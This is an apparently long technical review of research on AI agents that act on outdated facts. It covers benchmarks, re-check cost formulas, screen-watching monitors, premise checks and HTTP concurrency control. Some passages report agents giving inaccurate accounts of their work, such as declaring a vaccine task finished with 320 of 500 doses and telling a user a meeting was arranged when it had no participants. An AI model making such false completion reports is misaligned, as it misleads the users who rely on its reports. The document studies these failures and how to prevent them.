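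To see how much of this the disruptions caused, the researchers removed them and reran four models. All four did better, and their ranking changed, so a good score in a fixed environment was a poor guide to performance in a changing one. To learn how the disruptions caused failures, the researchers compared successful and failed runs and described three recurring patterns.

In one pattern, called stale-state execution, the agent continues with the plan it made before a change and repeats much the same tool calls without checking the state. In another, the agent notices an error but misreads its cause. For instance, when a new transit rule makes a passenger ineligible for a flight, the agent keeps retrying the booking with the passenger number in a different format, then picks another route that falls under the same rule. In the third pattern, the agent doesn't verify that its repair worked.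 After a warehouse's cooling system broke down, one agent needed to find 500 vaccine doses elsewhere. It found 320, dispatched them and declared the task finished.

These descriptions are useful, but they are weak evidence about causes. The paper calls stale-state execution dominant without giving a count for any pattern. Its example of stale-state execution also fits poorly. An agent asked to manage a field's irrigation assumed that a schedule existed, was told that it did not, and tried more than 20 guessed names for it. The agent kept to an assumption it had never confirmed, but it was not relying on a reading that had gone out of date.

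The researchers edited successful runs so that the agent diagnosed the disruption, read the state again before continuing and verified the outcome. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the edited runs completed 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 23.1% for one trained on unedited runs, and used less than half as many tool calls. Nearly all of the gain came from the 30 impossible tasks, where success rose from 47% to 61%. Success on the solvable tasks overall rose only from about 19.5% to 19.6%. Training on runs with fresh checks made the agent more efficient and better at recognising when a task was impossible, but did little to help it find another way to complete solvable tasks.

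*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents persist, from an experiment that varied what the agent had done before. The experiment gave six models simple jobs in a calendar, a task list and a mail program. In one job, the agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests" without announcing it, and ignores any field it doesn't recognise. When the agent schedules a second meeting, the tool definition in the agent's context lists "guests". Many agents still wrote "attendees", got an acceptance message and told the user that the meeting was arranged, although the stored meeting had no participants.

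Some of the other changes were close to mode changes, because the same command came to mean something else. For example, priority 1 was the highest priority in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other.

All agents did the same final job. They differed only in whether they had done an earlier job and, if so, which version it used. With complete documentation available, agents with no earlier job succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change. Agents whose earlier job used the current version always succeeded, while those whose earlier job used the old version succeeded in 26% to 49% of cases. The 49% was for cases like the calendar, where the new field name was visible to the agent.

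Earlier success had made the experienced agents stop checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents new to the job always searched it before their first change, but at most 6% of experienced agents did. The success rate after a change fell with experience, from 46% with one earlier job to 33% with three and 26% with ten. One model detected that a field had disappeared from the definition but kept it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

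An announcement that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the standing prompt to check the documentation first lowered success to 29%. Agents followed it in 98% of cases on the earlier job but in only 4% on the final one. When Xu and colleagues attached the same instruction to the final request, every agent searched and 99% succeeded, so the agents were able to check when told to at the right point. The researchers have not established why one success has such an effect. Their agents were also reusing a method, whereas the taxi agent reused a fact, so the result applies to the taxi agent only by analogy.

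A model may also settle on an action early within a single step. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured which action models preferred at successive points in their reasoning. Across 1,276 decisions, the preference became final at a median of 49% of the way through, so much of the written reasoning came after the choice had stopped changing. When the text contained an explicit commitment, it usually appeared hundreds of tokens after the preference became final. But the preferred action switched six times on average before it settled, and the measurement doesn't show whether a choice persists from one tool call to the next.

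### Seeing a change without using it

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than STT-Arena did, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents plan outings and journeys in simulations of six real cities. An agent might choose a restaurant that suits three friends, but then that restaurant becomes unavailable and another extends its opening hours. The agent decides when to look things up and when to move the simulated clock forward, but the events happen on schedule whatever it does.

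Nine models attempted 149 tasks in fixed and changing versions. Their average success rate was 19.1% when nothing changed, 5.7% when events affected the task, and 4.0% when unrelated events happened as well.

Agents observed every necessary event in only 14.1% of runs when all the events concerned the task, and in 11.8% when there were also unrelated events. They made between 72% and 95% of their lookups in the first third of the available time. In about a third of the runs where agents had read the affected information before it changed, they never read it again.

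Even among the runs that observed everything, 57% reached a wrong final decision in the simpler setting and 60% in the busier one. More than a third reported the changes correctly and still decided wrongly. Failure to use the news does not explain all of these wrong decisions. The tasks are difficult even in a city where nothing happens, as the 19.1% shows, so some of these runs would have gone wrong anyway.

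For three models, Zhou and colleagues added a comparison condition in which the agent received every necessary update without having to look for it. This helps distinguish agents' ability to use a change from their ability to find it.

| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 21.9% |
| Changes happen, and the agent receives them all | 16.3% |
| Changes happen, and the agent must find them | 7.2% |
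| The agent must find them among unrelated events | 5.4% |

Supplying the updates recovered 9.1 of the 14.7 points lost between the first row and the third, so on these tasks agents lost more by failing to find the changes than by failing to use them. The remaining 5.6 points could reflect poor use of the updates, but the task may also be harder once the plan needs revising. GPT-5.6 Sol lost three quarters of its success when it had to find the changes itself, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 38%. Gemini also looked things up about three times as often, but across all the models, more lookups did not reliably mean that an agent saw more of the relevant events, because it had to look up the thing that had changed.

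Su and colleagues give the clearest cases of an agent seeing information and not using it. In one of their conversations, a user books a health check for 6 May, with notes to fast beforehand and rest early. She returns on 5 June and asks how to plan her evening. Apart from the date, the conversation is the same as it would have been on 5 May. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its reasoning that 6 May had passed, but then told her to copy out the appointment details and try again tomorrow.

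In 342 of the 346 responses with visible reasoning from after the appointment date, the model wrote that the date had passed. Yet 120 of the final answers treated the appointment as still to come, including 116 where the model had just written that the date had passed. Trouble with basic date arithmetic doesn't explain the error, since all four models had answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly. The error was no less likely after a longer absence.

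Contradictory responses were far from universal, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of the 116, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84. An explanation based on the nature of language models has to account for the difference between the two DeepSeek versions.

The researchers then varied how the agent received the date. Putting it in the user's request reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Adding a short note that gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to none of 123. The traces show that the models had almost always worked out whether the appointment had passed, which suggests that this was not their main difficulty, although Su and colleagues infer that it was. More likely, the conclusion had more influence as a statement in the context than as a passing remark in the model's reasoning. That would fit Xu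 and colleagues' finding that an instruction worked when it was next to the request and failed when it was further away.

The note also seems to have led some models to replace one unsupported belief with another. More than half of the responses that followed it contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the records showed whether the user had gone. The program that counted these words also counted hedged mentions, so the true share of unfounded assumptions is probably lower.

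*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies how an agent's beliefs respond to observations that should correct them. It uses 100 cases, all from a simulated household, in which an agent neglected something it had just observed. Measurements showed that the agent's belief became strongly wrong after it acted but before any result came back, and that the contradicting observation then shifted the belief only slightly. Because the researchers selected only cases of neglect, the experiment can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that an agent's expectation of what its action will do can outweigh the report of what the action did.

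### How the explanations compare

Each explanation makes a prediction that somebody has tested by changing the supposed cause or by tracing what the model did with the information.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No sense of time | Supplying the time should improve decisions | A little without special training (Cheng and colleagues), a great deal with it (Siavoshian and colleagues) |
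| Persistence | Agents with an earlier success should check less than newcomers | They did, and more successes meant fewer checks (Xu and colleagues) |
| Failure to find the change | Supplying the change should restore success | It restored more than half of what was lost (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Failure to use the change | Models should err even after stating the change | Two did so often, one seldom and one never (Su and colleagues) |

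The failure labels in STT-Arena and LiveGeo are weaker evidence. In LiveGeo, a language model proposed a main cause for each failed run, with a separate review step, and attributed 79.4% of failures in the changing tasks to poor monitoring. Each run received only one label, so an agent that missed a closure and would have mishandled the news anyway counts only as a monitoring failure. Kadu and colleagues make a similar distinction between benchmarks that test whether agents fail when the world changes and their own design, which alters one element of the page to see whether the failure goes away.

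More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An agent might check too early because it has no sense of time, skip a second check because the first one worked, and then mishandle the change when a tool result happens to reveal it. Fixing one cause would leave the others, which may be why timestamps alone helped so little in TicToc.

Labels such as "stale-state execution" can also blur the difference between ignoring evidence and failing to foresee an unannounced change. The agent that wrote "attendees" had the word "guests" in its context, and the one that recommended preparing for a past appointment had written down that the date was past. Both had evidence against what they did. The taxi agent had none, so its mistake, if it made one, was to take the risk of not checking again. On most mornings a second lookup would have returned clinic A again, and a careful human assistant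 might have skipped it too.

A reviewer can usually tell whether the agent already had evidence against its belief by searching everything it had read before it acted for a line that conflicts with that belief. If there is such a line, the likely remedies are a better model or a more prominent statement of the fact. If there isn't, rewording the context won't help. Whether the agent should have looked again then depends on how often clinics move appointments at nine in the morning, how much effort a lookup takes, and how much harm a taxi to the wrong address would do.

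## Deciding when to check again

When the taxi agent was ready to book at 9:11, it could trust the location it had read at 9:02, look up the appointment again, or discard its work and replan the journey. Each option has a drawback, and a builder who can estimate how serious each one is can use those estimates to write a re-check policy, a rule for when an agent must read a fact again before relying on it.

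### Trust, check or redo

Let p be the chance that the stored fact is now wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong fact, c the loss from making a check, and s the loss from redoing the work. Trusting the old reading has an average loss of pL, and redoing the work has a loss of s every time. Checking has a loss of c, plus s whenever it reveals a change, so its average loss is c + ps.

If redoing the work costs $0.50 and a check costs $0.05, checking first is cheaper as long as p, the chance that the old result is out of date, is below 90%. Redoing the work without checking becomes competitive only when the check takes nearly as much work as the task. *When Nothing Announces the Change* includes a simulation in which some answers combined many records. Checking those answers saved nothing, because verifying all the records took as much work as deriving the answers again.

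For a single fact, the choice is usually between trusting and checking. The cost of redoing the work is then small beside L, and the agent should check when pL is greater than c. If changes arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance that none arrives during a time t is exp(−rt). A reading of age t is therefore stale with probability

p = 1 − exp(−rt).

Checking becomes worthwhile once L × [1 − exp(−rt)] exceeds c, which happens when

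t > −ln(1 − c/L) / r.

Suppose a record changes once every 30 days on average, a mistake costs $500 and a check costs $0.05. Then c/L is 0.0001, and the agent should check once the reading is older than about 0.0001 × 30 days, or 4.3 minutes. At that age, the chance that the record has changed is about one in 10,000, so the expected loss from relying on the reading is about $0.05, the same as the cost of a check.

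| Average time between changes | Loss from a mistake | Check once the reading is older than |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $500 | 4.3 minutes |
| 30 days | $50 | 43 minutes |
| 30 days | $5 | 7.2 hours |
| 3 days | $500 | 26 seconds |
| 300 days | $500 | 43 minutes |

On these figures, the taxi agent may have been right not to check the appointment again. If the clinic moves a given appointment once a month on average, and a mistake would cost $50 in wasted fare and a missed session, a nine-minute-old reading is good enough. If a mistake would cost $500, the agent should have checked again before 9:07.

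### What the formula assumes

The formula treats changes as equally likely at any moment, but real changes cluster. A clinic moves appointments during office hours, and moves a whole day's appointments when a doctor is ill. A builder with access to the edit history can estimate separate rates for day and night, or for the last day before an appointment. The rate should also include only changes that would make the action wrong, not harmless ones like the insurance limit that fell from 1,000 to 850.

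Often nobody knows how frequently a record changes, and a long period without changes doesn't rule out a fairly high rate. A record that changes once every 30 days on average would still go 90 days without a change 5% of the time, so that rate remains barely plausible after 90 quiet days. Guessing a middle value can also make the agent check too late. Suppose a record is equally likely to change every 3 days or every 300 days on average. With the $500 loss, the agent should check after 51 seconds, but a guess of 30 days would have it wait 4.3 minutes. Over short periods, the average risk depends on the average of the two rates, which comes almost entirely from the faster one.

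Some facts change back. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, study agents that start work with a briefing of facts that were all true when they received it. In their model a fact stops being true at rate λ and becomes true again at rate μ, so the chance that a reading of age t is wrong is

p = λ/(λ + μ) × [1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t)].

If a path closes and reopens at equal rates, p levels off at 50%, so a very old reading is no evidence of whether the path is open now. If μ = 0, the fact never returns to its old value and the expression reduces to the earlier one.

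The formula also counts a check's benefit to only one use, although every later use of the same reading benefits too. If an agent uses a fact u times a day and refreshes it every T days, its daily cost is about c/T for checks and LurT/2 for mistakes. This cost is lowest at T = √(2c/(Lur)). For the record with the $5 loss, 20 uses a day shorten the best interval from 7.2 hours to about 4.2. Wu and colleagues' scheduler similarly multiplies the value of a check by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer is likely to remain useful.

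### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent has had a customer's shipping address in memory for sixty days, and nothing has contradicted it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that this address may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for sending something valuable. A score computed from the memory alone, such as its age or the model's confidence in it, would be the same for both shipments, so the policy for checking again must also take into account what the agent is about to do.

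If the action is irreversible, L includes all the losses that undoing it would have prevented. Under the earlier formula, the agent would simply check more often, but that formula assumes that checks are always right. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption and let the agent decline to act, with a penalty for declining.

Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining costs $20 in delay and annoyance. The chance that the address is wrong falls to 1.2% if the check confirms it and rises to 50% if the check contradicts it.

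- When a mistake costs $30, even a contradicting check leaves an expected loss of only $15, less than the $20 for declining. The agent would ship anyway, so it shouldn't pay for the check.
- When a mistake costs $500, a confirming check leaves an expected loss of about $6 and a contradicting one leaves $250. The result decides what the agent should do, so the check is worth buying.
- When a mistake costs $2,000, even a confirming check leaves an expected loss of about $24. The agent should decline without checking.

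If a check costs five cents, it is worth making only between about $41 and about $1,635. A perfect check would remove the upper limit. So for an irreversible action, checking a more reliable source can be worth more than getting a newer reading from the same source, and a customer's own confirmation may be the only check reliable enough.

Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard that makes this calculation before an agent acts. In one test, they varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the evidence fixed. The gate required checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It let no harmful actions through in the high-loss cases, while a version that didn't take the loss into account let them through in 64.2% of those cases. The researchers supplied the losses themselves, and in a real deployment somebody has to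 supply them too. If that person underestimates the harm of a misdirected parcel, the gate will skip checks it should have required.

### Checking every time, or by the clock

Few builders have good values of r and L for every fact, so they use simpler policies.

| Policy | When the agent checks | Wasted calls | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | Before every use | Every check of an unchanged fact | Few, if the checks are reliable |
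| Expiry time | When a reading reaches a set age | Refreshing facts that seldom change | Those that happen before the reading expires |
| Event trigger | When something suggests a change | False alarms | Silent ones, and ones whose signs the agent misreads |
| Premise check | Before an action, on the facts behind it | Confirming facts that still hold | Those in facts that nobody listed |

Always checking is a sensible default when a lookup costs five cents and a mistake costs $500, but it works badly when checks use up effort that the task needs. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, running each task once with correct memories and once with stale ones. Agents completed 35.5% of the runs when they never checked and 11.0% when they always did. Always checking reduced harmful actions from 19.0% of the assessed cases to 6.3%, but it also blocked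 nearly half of the safe actions.

AMV-Guard did better on the same tasks. It completed 28.0% of runs, took harmful actions in 7.9%, and used less than half as many resources on checks, but it finished fewer tasks than an agent that never checked. A simpler version that did not adjust its plan after each check completed slightly more runs, 30.5%, but used more resources on checks. These results suggest that selective checking improves safety with fewer resources than constant checking, but still completes fewer tasks than not checking at all.

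In *ERRAND*, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B carries out orders in a simulated world of sites and paths for 2,000 steps, and each check takes up a step that it could have spent on an order. With no limit on checks, a policy of checking at every opportunity spent 70.7% of all steps on checks. Its success rate was still 4.5 percentage points lower than that of Wu and colleagues' scheduler under a limit of 12 checks per 100 steps. Without a limit, the scheduler used only 11.0% of steps for checks. These figures are weak evidence about an agent whose lookup takes a fraction of a second, since most of the time spent on checking in this world goes to reaching the place where the fact can be checked.

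When every policy worked under the same limit, the choice of what to check mattered more than the decision to check at all.

| Policy, at 12 checks per 100 steps | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
| Fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| Check at every opportunity | 61.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' scheduler | 71.9% |

One item in the briefing was the specification of a fuse. Under the policy of checking at every opportunity, the agent rechecked the specification at step 503, then used the rest of its allowed checks on other items. The specification changed at step 641, and at step 720 the agent delivered the wrong fuse. In the paired run, the scheduler used no checks on this item, but at step 690 another errand happened to take the agent to the same place, where it saw the new specification.

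Whenever a tool result happens to contain a fact that the agent already holds, the harness can compare the two and, if they agree, reset the fact's age. Facts that the agent meets often then stay fresh without extra calls, and the agent can save its deliberate checks for the rest.

Expiry times are the most familiar policy because web browsers and caches use them. They need only a clock in the harness, which is useful because most models judge elapsed time poorly. But an expiry time is a guess about how quickly a fact changes, and it fails when the guess is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested schedules based on published estimates of how long each kind of fact lasts. When the estimates fitted the simulated world, the schedules reached 68.3% success, about as good as the scheduler. As the true rates moved away from the estimates, success fell to 46.7%, while the scheduler stayed between 66.5%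 and 69.7%. The scheduler's advantage also depended on good estimates, and it lost 13 points when its beliefs about which facts had changed were poorly calibrated.

### Letting events trigger the check

With an event trigger, an agent checks again when there is a sign that something has happened, rather than after a set time. Screens provide many such signs, but most agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks go for long stretches without observing the screen. They take a screenshot, reason for several seconds, act, wait for a fixed time and take another screenshot. If a dialog opens while the agent is reasoning, the agent doesn't see it until the next screenshot.

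Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, built NightWatch to observe the screen in between. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters examines frames from the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether an error message has appeared or whether the button that the agent is about to click is still there. The small model never chooses what the agent does. Ordinary code compares the probability of each answer with a threshold and then intervenes:

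- While the agent is reasoning, a new dialog, error or page makes the code cancel the reasoning and start the step again from a fresh screenshot.
- Just before a click, the code discards it if the target has moved, changed or disappeared behind something else.
- After an action, the code wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled, so the agent doesn't sit through a fixed wait.

In one test game, the agent had to click a cyan swatch among several that rotated. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then an orange swatch had moved into that position. NightWatch estimated a 97% chance that the target had gone, so it discarded the click. The agent then chose again from the current screen.

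Su and colleagues tested the system on 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, whose web pages change while the agent works. They ran every task three times. These are the results with the larger of their two agents, which ran on MiMo-V2.6-Flash:

| Measure | Usual loop | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop: success | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Desktop: time per task outside reasoning | 197.4 s | 132.7 s |
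| Desktop: total time per task | 666.0 s | 614.7 s |
| Desktop: actions after the screen had changed | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Changing web pages: success | 39.5% | 44.2% |

Time outside reasoning fell by 33%, but total time fell by only 8%, because the agent spends most of a task reasoning. The differences in success are about as large as the variation between runs, and the smaller agent succeeded on 34.7% of the web tasks both with and without NightWatch.

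The desktop results are mainly evidence about waiting. NightWatch discarded only 0.03 actions per task there, so most of the time savings came from waking the agent sooner. The fall from 17.4% to 8.3% is based on counting any noticeable change anywhere on the screen. When Su and colleagues counted only changes at the target, the figures were 1.2% and 0.8%.

The web tasks are a better test of whether the system prevents stale actions. On these tasks, switching off the check before each click raised the share of stale actions, those whose target had changed, from 3.6% to 15.9% and lowered the success rate from 44.2% to 36.1%. But the check has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. A rival method, PUSV, cancels a click if the pixels have changed too much since the agent last looked. It succeeded on 33.3% of the same tasks, less than the usual loop, because it could not distinguish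 a dashboard's routine refresh from a change that mattered.

NightWatch cannot help when the screen changes faster than the agent can choose an action. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed every run, both with and without NightWatch. It needed about nine seconds of reasoning per action on these tasks, so even after starting again from a new screenshot, it often made another outdated click. NightWatch also cannot react to changes that aren't on the screen. If the taxi agent had been working in a browser with only the taxi firm's page open, the receptionist's edit would not have triggered NightWatch.

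### Events that do not name what they change

A user tells an assistant that she cycles to work every day. Months later she mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball. She never says that she has stopped cycling, but the assistant should infer it and not plan her commute by bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, with the two statements hidden in long conversation histories. In half of them, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the new statement concerns something else that affects the old one, like the broken leg.

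The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, for 1,200 in all. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of them correctly.

| Kind of question | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Makes a request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The models usually recognised the change when asked about it, but usually went along with a user who had overlooked it. For agents, this gap matters more than the overall score, because users build assumptions into their requests and seldom ask whether those assumptions still hold. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

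Systems that manage an agent's memory did not help much. The strongest existing one, LightMem, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the direct questions, so the evidence was mostly available. But when LightMem first stored that statement, it marked the outdated memory as needing an update only 3.3% of the time, even though it had access to that memory. It therefore usually kept both statements, and the model had to choose between them.

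Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, does more work when a statement arrives. It looks for memories the statement might affect, even indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated or unknown. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. On ordinary requests, the prototype scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

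The "unknown" mark may be the most useful part for a re-check policy. Concluding from one remark that a user no longer cycles takes judgement, and the system may get it wrong. It takes much less judgement to see that it's worth asking her before planning the route.

### Checking the facts behind an action

Often nothing alerts the agent to a change. For example, a user asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent finds the matching account, pays it, and stores the account in its memory. Between sessions, the number is reassigned to someone else. When asked to pay the same number again, the agent uses the stored account without repeating the lookup and sends the money to the wrong person.

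*When Nothing Announces the Change* opens with this example, and its benchmark, StaleWorld, measures how often such things happen across 787 tasks in AppWorld. An agent does each task six times, with a memory that carries over between runs. The stable version of the world never changes, but in the other version the researchers alter the database after the third run without notice, so the last three runs have a different right answer or recipient.

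The stable version serves as a control, since agents improve with practice and some tasks are hard. With ordinary memory, which retrieves the most similar earlier note, the success rate in the changed world fell from 0.784 in the first three runs to 0.184 in the last three. In the stable world it rose from 0.786 to 0.834. The total loss from the change was therefore 0.648, which is the 0.600 drop plus the 0.048 that the agent would otherwise have gained. For an agent without memory, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.028.

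Instead of relying on ordinary memory, an agent can store each result with the facts that justified it. For the payment, these are the phone number, the contact it belongs to and that contact's account. Before the agent reuses the result, a short program reads the same facts again without calling the language model. If they all match, the agent uses the stored account; otherwise, it solves the task from scratch.

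The main comparison covers 700 tasks, and the researchers wrote checks by hand for nearly all of them. The table gives results for the last three runs. Resource use is measured in tool calls, with a model call counting as five and every thousand tokens as one.

| Approach | Success, stable world | Success, changed world | Cost per success, stable | Cost per success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
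| No memory | 0.724 | 0.689 | 206.7 | 219.3 |
| Ordinary memory | 0.834 | 0.184 | 82.8 | 379.1 |
| Memory with premise checks | 0.807 | 0.706 | 86.8 | 162.9 |

Across the full set of action tasks, agents with ordinary memory acted on the wrong target, for instance by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 runs after the change. Agents with premise checks made this error once, and so did agents with no memory. When only unrelated records changed, none of 3,271 checks rejected a memory that was still good. In a separate simulation, a policy that rejected a memory after any change to the data did so needlessly 41.3% of the time on one class of queries.

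Every task in StaleWorld's changed version has a change that matters, but such changes are less common in real use. Combining the two columns of success rates in different proportions shows that ordinary memory would succeed more often than no memory if fewer than about 18% of tasks had such a change. Below about 5%, it would even succeed slightly more often than memory with premise checks. This comparison treats a payment to a stranger as no worse than an unfinished task. Ordinary memory might be a reasonable choice for an agent that only answers questions in a setting that changes slowly. For an agent that sends money, the 143 runs should matter more than a few percentage points of success.

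The researchers compared premise checks with expiry times on 49 tasks. They ran each task ten times, with harmless and harmful changes at irregular moments, and set memories to expire after two, three or four runs.

| Policy | Overall success | Success after harmful changes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 60.6% | 12.0% | 88.2 |
| Expiry after 2 runs | 81.2% | 69.6% | 112.9 |
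| Expiry after 3 runs | 82.2% | 70.1% | 99.1 |
| Expiry after 4 runs | 80.0% | 65.8% | 91.3 |
| Premise checks | 90.8% | 89.1% | 58.9 |

A short expiry time wasted effort refreshing memories that were still correct, and still missed changes that came just after a refresh. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of premise checks, because this version of the system also repeats stored actions without calling the model and tells the agent exactly which fact has changed. Those additions account for some of its cost advantage.

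### The facts that nobody listed

A premise check covers only the facts on its list. To answer which song in a library has the most plays, StaleWorld's lower-call checks store the play counts of the top three songs and the list of songs in the library. These checks detect a drop in the leader's count. StaleWorld also tested raising the count of a lower-ranked song until it overtook the leader. The stored counts and the list of songs did not change, so this kind of check missed all 18 such cases. Reading every song caught all 18, but took an average of 27.6 calls instead of 8.8.

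Handwritten checks also take work that many builders won't do. In another version, the language model writes a checking program after it solves a task, and the harness tests that the program only reads data and is cheap enough to be useful. The model wrote an acceptable program for 54 of 87 tasks of unfamiliar kinds. After the change, agents with these programs had about the same success rate as agents without memory (0.559 against 0.552), at 23% lower cost. But three of the programs approved an outdated memory because they didn't check a fact that mattered.

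Letting the agent decide at the moment of action whether to check again works worse. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six memories about a business and let them inspect the source records of two. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and nobody should use it again. A newer record had withdrawn that ban. Then a competitor cut its prices, which made the discount the obvious response.

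When the memory contained the ban, the agents inspected the ban's source in about one run in five. They inspected the same memory in two thirds of runs when it did not contain the ban, so the ban's settled wording seems to have discouraged them from looking. The ban was out of date in 150 runs, and the agents followed it in 116 of them. When Nakayashiki spent one of the same two checks on the ban's source, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145, which shows that the agents could use the correction once they had it.

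Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory did not clearly change which memories the agents inspected. In a related scenario, adding one sentence telling them to prefer memories that limit an action under consideration raised correct decisions by 89 percentage points. That instruction suits cases where the outdated memory is a prohibition, and there's no reason to expect it to help with an outdated phone number. Still, the result suggests that a general rule about which facts to check can work even when nobody knows in advance which one has changed. Raising the budget from two checks to four, for six memories, also increased the share of runs in which agents inspected the prohibition's source from 17.0% to 88.7%.

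A builder can attach the list of facts to check to the tool itself, so that checking doesn't depend on the agent's choice. For example, the harness can look up the recipient's account every time a payment tool is called, regardless of what account details the agent already has. If the list would be long, the builder can use the cost formula to rank it, putting first the facts that change often, are easy to look up and would do a lot of harm if wrong.

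### After the last check

Each of these policies shortens the gap between check and use without closing it. If ten seconds pass between the last check and the commit, a record that changes once a month will have changed in about four cases per million. If each mistake costs $500, the expected loss is about a fifth of a cent per action, which few builders would pay to remove. On a screen that changes every ten seconds on average, the same gap makes the reading stale 63% of the time. NightWatch's final check before a click takes about a quarter of a second, but in the web tests 3.6% of its targeted actions still reached a target that had changed since the agent's screenshot.

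StaleWorld cannot measure this remaining risk because its databases change only between runs, never while an agent is working. An average rate is also a poor estimate of the risk when somebody stands to gain from the error, because an attacker who can see the check happen can make the change immediately afterwards. Checking more often only gives the attacker more opportunities, so closing the gap requires a test at the commit itself.

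## Making an action depend on the current state

Even when an agent looks something up just before changing it, somebody else's edit can reach the system in between, because the lookup and the change are separate requests. Ordinary tasks often contain such a gap. Lilienthal and Hong examined tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office environments. They left out tasks that did not suit the question, including any that need only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, the correct sequence of calls included an early call that reads something and a later call that assumes it has stayed the same. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting in it. The count does not measure how often a change actually happens between the two calls.

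Having a model rewrite the users' requests to encourage fresh checks and single-step actions barely helped, reducing the number of plans with a gap only from 55 to 53. Combining the two calls into one tool did more, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. If changes arrive at random, that makes a change about 24 times less likely to fall in the gap. Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tools atomic, meaning that nothing can interrupt them, but the remaining 0.07 seconds suggests that the two calls still run one after the other.

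### Putting the test inside the write

A database can run the test and the change as one step. The request to change a record includes a condition, such as "only if the version number is still 17". The database blocks other changes to the record while it tests the condition and either makes the change or reports that it changed nothing. Any other edit therefore happens either before the test, which takes it into account, or after the change is complete.

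H. T. Kung and John Robinson described a general form of this method in 1981 and called it optimistic concurrency control. It is optimistic because it assumes that conflicts are rare, so everybody works without reserving anything and the system checks for conflicts only at the end. The alternative is to lock the record from the first reading until the change. That suits a program that finishes in milliseconds, but an agent may spend nine minutes comparing taxi firms, and a receptionist could not edit the appointment during that time.

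Web services use the same idea to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another's work, which Fielding and Reschke (2014) call the "lost update" problem in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*. When a server sends out a record, it attaches a short tag, the ETag, which changes whenever the record does. To update the record, a program sends the tag back in an If-Match header. MDN's *412 Precondition Failed* gives the example of a wiki, where the tag can be a hash, a short code computed from the page's content.

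NHS Wales' *Concurrency control*, a standard for health-service software, specifies the server's replies. The server makes the change if the tag matches and must return error 412, "Precondition Failed", if it doesn't. If the program sent no tag, the server must return error 428, which means a tag is required. This last rule is especially useful with agents, because a model can't skip the check by leaving out the tag.

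Suppose an agent reads an appointment tagged "a41" and wants to move it to 11:00. Before the agent sends its update, a receptionist changes the appointment's clinic, and the tag becomes "b07". The agent's update still carries "a41", so the server rejects it with a 412 error, and the receptionist's change is kept.

The taxi booking is harder because it depends on a fact in the clinic's system, but the commit happens in the taxi firm's. IETF's *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), a proposal and not yet a standard, warns against using a tag from one record as a condition on another. The taxi firm's server cannot check whether the clinic's tag is current.

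### Coding tools and changed files

Coding agents often work on files that a programmer also has open. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a file by replacing an exact piece of old text with new text. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 rejected any edit to a file that the agent had not read in the conversation, or that had changed on disk since the agent read it. This version check covered the whole file, so a colleague's correction to a comment on line 900 would block an edit to line 12.

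Version 2.1.208, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates to 13 July, relaxed the rule. The tool now allows an edit to a changed file if the old text still matches the current content exactly and unambiguously, and if Claude Code can read the file without asking the user's permission. Otherwise, the agent has to read the file again. In effect, Anthropic replaced a version check with a check that the text to be replaced is still there.

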